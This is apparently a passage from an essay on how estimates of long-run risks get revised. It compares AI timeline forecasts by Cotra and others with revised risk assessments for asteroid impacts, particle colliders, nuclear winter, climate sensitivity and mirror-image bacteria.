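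If she had used the 68%, the best-known figure of 2020, without adjustment, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year and the 22 years in the table would have fallen to 18. That would have removed a little over a third of the error. The same paper also reported faster progress for some systems of the type behind GPT-3. A forecaster who gave those results more weight would have come closer, but there were few of them and she would have needed a reason to prefer them. Someone in 2020 could have known that the rate was doubtful and would have had some reason to think it too low, but the size of the error became clear only with later measurements.

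Yudkowsky did not predict this particular mistake. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and by 2026 none had appeared. Most progress had come from more computation and better algorithms, as assumed in the model. Alexander gives him credit for a broader argument, that either the current approach would succeed quickly or researchers would find another before the 2050s. He had also been willing to bet at even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But shortly after ChatGPT's release in 2022, he guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long from there, so his record is mixed.

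Some defenders replied that Cotra's estimate was a rough upper limit on the date rather than a best guess. This fits the logic of the model, since a cleverer method could always need less computation, but it is harder to reconcile with Cotra's own probabilities, which were close to the model's output. Others pointed to her forecast of spending, which was much closer than the one superforecasters made two years later. In 2020 she used her model to project that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single AI by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

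Yudkowsky objected to Kokotajlo's use of the spreadsheet, saying that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition must come first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions but said that the model had changed his. Even a flexible model can be useful if it shows which number two people disagree about. In this case, that would have led them to algorithmic progress, which researchers could measure.

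One reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. The reader suggested that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that there was only one suitable study to use, and that rounding its figure up would still have given a date that was far too late. The reader replied that the list of changes in 2022 showed how many other numbers she could have altered. That list is weak evidence either way, because when a forecaster's friends have good arguments, she may make the same revision whether she is following the arguments or her friends.

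### Shared influences and unsettled dates

These forecasters are few and they influence one another. Kokotajlo built on Cotra's spreadsheet, Lifland thinks her 2022 revision helped change his mind, and Kokotajlo moved his estimate to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. A shift by all of them in the same direction is therefore much weaker evidence than several independent judgements would be. They also chose to publish their reasons, which may make them unlike forecasters who revise in private or never revise.

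Researchers have now measured some of the inputs, such as spending and algorithmic progress, and the measurements show that Cotra's 30% was too low. Nobody can yet check her median of 2052, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander calls that date about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts. If progress stalls, 2052 may turn out to be closer than 2030.

The Automated Coder may provide an earlier test. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and Lifland gives it 35%. Its arrival by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and its absence would favour Lifland's by about 1.4. Neither outcome would be strong evidence of who had revised for better reasons. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a slowdown before 2028 would leave them untested.

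## Risk assessments in physics, astronomy, climate science and biology

Readers of AI forecasts often have to guess how much of a revision came from new evidence. Scientists who assess other long-run risks usually publish the measurements and calculations behind each estimate, so readers can check which are new.

### Asteroids

Astronomers have lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact mainly through new observations. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, put a person's yearly risk of dying in an impact at about one in a million, or perhaps a half or a third of that. Most of that risk came from rare objects large enough to fill the air with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre within ten years, in a project called the Spaceguard Survey. By the time of the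 National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), astronomers had found nearly 85% of them, and none of those found had a significant chance of striking within a century.

The council gives an average of about 700,000 years between impacts by asteroids of this size, or about a 1 in 7,000 chance of an impact in any century. If astronomers know that 85% of the asteroids will miss, only the other 15% add to the risk, and the chance falls to about 1 in 47,000, assuming that the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the known ones. The survey also had about a 1 in 8,200 chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth this century, which balanced this likely fall, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

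The survey did not make the Earth safer. The council compares it to looking both ways before crossing a street, which doesn't affect the cars. An asteroid is either on course to hit the Earth or it isn't, and 1 in 7,000 was a fair estimate for people who did not yet know the paths.

Even in this case, part of the revision came from new calculations. The council reports that expected deaths from impacts, averaged over many thousands of years, fell from more than 1,000 a year to 91, and it attributes the drop to the survey. But Morrison had expected about 100 deaths a year from undiscovered large asteroids alone once the survey reached 90%. The council's figure covers asteroids of every size, and the survey had reached only 85% by then, so something other than discoveries must have lowered the estimate.

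One cause was a smaller estimate of how many asteroids exist. Morrison thought there were about 1,100 wider than 1 kilometre, of which astronomers had found nearly 60%, or about 660. The council put the total at about 940, of which astronomers had found about 800. The table shows the share found for each combination of estimated total and number found.

| | Estimated total of 1,100 | Estimated total of 940 |
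|---|---|---|
| 660 found | 60% | 70% |
| 800 found | 73% | 85% |

New discoveries account for 13 to 15 of the 25 points, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower estimate of the total accounts for the rest. That estimate combines evidence and argument. Astronomers base it partly on how often their telescopes pick up asteroids already in the catalogue, since frequent repeats suggest that few are missing, and partly on models of what the telescopes can detect.

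Other changes to the calculation used decades-old facts. In 2003 the planetary scientist H. J. Melosh argued that waves from an asteroid falling in the ocean would mostly break on the continental shelf and do little damage. He drew on a 1968 report that used data from nuclear explosions to show that such waves would make a poor weapon against submarines. The council included a lower estimate of tsunami deaths but warned that the reduction might not be justified.

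Another reinterpretation of existing evidence raised the estimated risk. In 1908 an object exploded over Siberia and flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Scientists had estimated the energy of the blast at 10 to 20 megatons, but simulations by Mark Boslough and David Crawford suggested that 3 to 5 megatons would be enough to cause the damage, because the momentum of the falling object drives the blast downwards. Smaller objects are more common, so the average interval between such events would be a few hundred years instead of about 2,000.

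Boslough (2019) later called expected deaths per year a "flawed and confusing" measure. It stands in for losses that nobody can quantify, such as the famines and wars that an impact might set off, but it is easy to estimate. The charity evaluator GiveWell cites a 2012 presentation that lowered the estimate to 64 deaths per year, on track for 33 by 2030.

*Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics*, a 2015 review, concluded that astronomers had "mostly retired" the risk of an unexpected impact by a globally devastating asteroid. They have made less progress with smaller ones. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and Masiero, 2023) estimated that catalogues contained about 38% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, and would contain about 76% after five years of observations by a planned space telescope. An asteroid of about that size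 strikes roughly once in 30,000 years and can devastate a region. If none of the known ones will hit this century, the chance of such an impact this century is about 1 in 480 now and would be about 1 in 1,250 after the telescope's survey.

### Particle colliders

Physicists have relied on arguments from facts they already had to assess whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth, because they have no survey that could settle the question. Fears about a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States led to a report on three possible disasters. The collider might make a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Or it might cause *vacuum decay*, in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light.

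The report's main argument was that collisions like those in a collider have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit other matter at high energies. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they would almost certainly have done so long before anyone built a collider.

A sceptic can object that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this objection for the Large Hadron Collider by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, they would already have consumed dense stars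 that astronomers can see are very old. The argument needed new calculations of how black holes grow, but it used existing measurements of cosmic rays and the ages of stars. It also avoids the observation selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if the dense stars were missing.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to remove that effect in a different way. They accepted that the Earth's survival is no evidence against frequent disasters, an assumption that Thomas rejects. For most disasters they relied on the survival of other planets and old stars. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because its effects would arrive at the speed of light and nobody could see them coming, so for that they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

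Suppose vacuum decay destroys any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region survives until time t is then e^(−t/τ), so the share of observers who live on planets formed at time t is proportional to

(rate of planet formation at t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ is small, few regions last long enough to form planets late, and nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. For example, suppose half of all habitable planets would form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half 9 billion years after. If τ is 1 billion years, only 1.8% of observers live on the later planets. If τ is 10 billion years, 40% do. Living on a later planet is therefore evidence for a τ of 10 billion years over 1 billion, with a likelihood ratio of about 22.

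Using a published estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a τ below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence, which they rounded to at most one such disaster per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion. That figure depends on the factor of 1,000 and the rest of the reasoning being correct. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, even a small chance of a mistake in that reasoning could contribute more to the total risk than the figure itself.

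*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a published reply, identified what it called a "fundamental error". Many disasters threaten a planet only once it exists. A strangelet, for example, might destroy one planet without preventing others from forming nearby later. Early and late planets would face the same danger between their formation and the arrival of observers. In the example above, half of all observers would live on the later planets whatever the value of τ, so the Earth's formation date would provide no evidence about the risk. The objection matters less for the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which uses the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, where the inference is sound if their other assumptions hold.

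### Simulations of nuclear winter

A computer simulation calculates what follows from its starting figures and equations, so a new result by itself is an argument rather than evidence. Simulation results for *nuclear winter*, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, have changed substantially without new observations of the event.

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 °C and −25 °C after a large nuclear war. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the warmth of the oceans, and some people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer climate model and found that 150 million tonnes of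 smoke would cool the Earth's surface by 7 °C to 8 °C on average for several years. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1983 one, which is a temperature on land rather than a global average.

A simulation can test only the assumptions that researchers vary. If they always start with 150 million tonnes of smoke high in the atmosphere, more runs won't show whether burning cities would put that much there. Observations can help answer that question. In 2017, satellites tracked smoke from Canadian wildfires rising into the stratosphere, which gave researchers new evidence about how smoke behaves, though smoke from burning cities may behave differently.

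### Climate sensitivity

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is roughly how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. Doubling it with everything else fixed would cause about 1.2 °C of warming, but changes in water vapour and clouds add an uncertain amount. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord describes how the official range changed. For about 40 years, scientists put the sensitivity between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave this range about a two-thirds chance of being right, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. In its latest assessment, the IPCC narrowed the range to between 2.5 °C and 4 °C and gave a 95% chance that the sensitivity is below 5 °C.

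*An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) had reached a similar two-thirds range of 2.6 °C to 3.9 °C. It combined three lines of evidence: how clouds and other feedbacks work, how the climate has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how it changed in the distant past. It found that a value below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against a value above 4.5 °C.

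Combining lines of evidence can narrow a range even if none of them is new. Suppose a scientist gives a 1 in 6 chance to a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, and then realises that each of three independent lines of evidence is half as likely if the sensitivity is that high as if it is lower. Her odds fall from 1 to 5 to 1 to 40, a probability of 2.4%. If two of the lines depend on the same assumption and should count as one, her probability falls only to 4.8%. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that such judgement matters, since few scientists fully understand all the lines and each requires assumptions that nobody can prove.

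Their revision came partly from new arguments, because much of the evidence they combined was already in the literature. But they also had several more years of warming data and newer research on clouds, which the IPCC did not have when it gave the wider range in 2013. To estimate how much each contributed, someone could apply their method to the data available in 2013 and compare the result with both ranges.

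### Ord's revisit of his 2020 estimates

Ord used climate change to separate two reasons why a risk estimate can fall. People had lowered emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger itself, and he called this change causal. The narrower range for climate sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along, a change he called evidential. The evidential category covers everything people learn about a risk, so it includes revisions driven by arguments as well as by observations.

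Even for emissions, it can be hard to separate a change in the risk from a change in the evidence about it. Ord notes that the world is now heading for a level between the two lowest of the four standard pathways scientists once used, well below the highest. He credits human action but also says scientists chose the pathways somewhat arbitrarily. The highest may never have been likely, in which case part of the fall in expected emissions reflects better evidence.

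In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes over the next hundred years. In the talk, he gave only the direction each estimate had moved. The table adds the main changes he described. He applied his labels only to climate, so applying them to the other causes extends his idea.

| Cause | Estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 | Changes in the danger | Changes in knowledge |
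|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Lower emissions | Less chance of very high sensitivity |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | War in Ukraine, a likely arms race, less money for arms-control work | None singled out |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | New vaccine technology, AI that could help people misuse biology | Covid exposed weak institutions and showed that vaccines could be ready within a year |
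| AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | A race between large companies, more attention from governments | None singled out |

Ord gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed much. His estimate for climate change could halve, or the one for nuclear war could double, and either would still round to 1 in 1,000. Readers who saw only the unchanged figures might conclude that nothing had happened.

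Later observations can also reverse the direction of an update. On the forum page for *The Precipice Revisited*, a long run of unusually hot weather worried one commenter, who suggested that "mixed" might describe climate change better. Someone replied that recent observations were within the range climate models had predicted. If so, the heat has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those models and should change the estimate little.

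### Mirror-image bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite versions. Nobody has made them, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues say they think that doing so is at least a decade away. They warned that such bacteria might evade the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. They wrote that most of them had been "initially skeptical" of the danger.

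Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes how scientists changed their minds about mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest research for the American government to fund, and they enthusiastically proposed work on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalled that no immunologist was in the room. At about the same time the biologist Kevin Esvelt began to study the risks. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a specialist in infectious disease, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, also hoping for reassurance, but none of them could give it. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and its members grew more worried as their attempts failed.

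No one had observed a mirror bacterium causing harm, so the case for danger came largely from reasoning about biology that specialists already knew. Some of the argument was also old, since chemists at Purdue University had briefly raised a similar concern after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. The biologists who met in 2019 corrected an omission by learning the relevant immunology. Some of them had not considered the danger before, so for them it was also a case of awareness growth.

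New evidence also mattered, because it made mirror bacteria seem more achievable. Relman said that the argument had been almost entirely theoretical 20 years earlier. Since then, chemists had learned to make larger mirror molecules, and biologists had come closer to building cells from non-living parts. In an invented example, this progress leads a biologist to raise her estimate of the chance that someone could create mirror bacteria this century from 10% to 40%. The argument leads her to raise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe if they do from 1% to 20%. Her overall estimate rises from 0.1% to 8%. The progress alone would have raised it to 0.4%, and the argument alone to 2%.

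The revision is more persuasive because of who changed their minds. Kate Adamala had shared a government grant to explore mirror life, and Glass had worked on synthetic cells for about 20 years. Two researchers who had been excited about developing mirror life also report changing their minds in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. Scientists have reasons to look hard for a flaw in an argument against their own field, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from people who were worried from the start.

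Critics dispute both parts of the case. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early to broadly halt research that might produce medicines. Andrew Ellington, a biologist in Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and survive poorly. Others point out that the immune system already recognises some molecules in both their left-handed and right-handed forms. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the central claim.

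Institutions have mostly favoured caution. According to Ornes, UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror cell. Think Global Health published a statement by researchers that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend that the American government start early on slow measures such as laws and treaties.

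Many of these institutions relied on the same scientists and their 299-page technical report, so their responses are not independent confirmations of the danger. Some of the scientists also helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold the workshop recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helps pay for the fund and earlier paid for Esvelt's research on biological risks, but these connections don't make the argument wrong.

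A funder can accept the recommendation not to create mirror bacteria without settling the probability of a catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues see limited benefits in creating them, because there are other ways to make useful mirror molecules. If they are right, even a small chance of a global catastrophe is enough reason not to proceed. The probability matters more for research that has clear medical uses but might also make mirror bacteria easier to create. Even the scientists who are worried about mirror bacteria disagree about how much of that research to restrict.

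### What makes an argument-driven revision reliable

An argument is easier to trust when its premises are explicit enough for critics to challenge one at a time. Tegmark and Bostrom stated how the danger affects the number of observers on planets of each age, which let a critic find the exact step that fails for some disasters. They also thank three colleagues for finding loopholes in their first version. If they had said only that the Earth's late formation was reassuring, nobody could have worked out that the inference worked better for vacuum decay than for strangelets.

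The people who check an argument should be able to reach a different answer. In 2008, the physicist Rainer Plaga claimed that metastable black holes from a collider, which would decay slowly instead of vanishing almost at once, might be dangerous. *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) responded in detail and cited two other safety studies of the Large Hadron Collider from the same year. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both one of these and the study of dense stars, so those two are not fully independent. A separate team wrote the other cited study. A second team adds most when it uses different data or methods, because repeating the same calculation mainly catches arithmetic errors.

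People who make an argument should also say which observation would overturn it. The argument about dense stars would fail if astronomers found that the stars were much younger than they had thought, or that far fewer cosmic rays reached them. A high climate sensitivity would become more plausible if new research showed that the last ice age was much colder than scientists now estimate. Adamala and colleagues say that "compelling evidence" of safety would change their recommendation, but they do not say what particular result would be enough.

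Researchers who warn about mirror organisms could be more specific about what evidence would change their estimate of the danger. This would not require anyone to make a mirror organism, since they already propose studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules. Before the study begins, they and their critics could each write down how much every possible result would change their estimate. If no result would change either side's estimate, the study would not test their disagreement, though it might still be useful to medicine.
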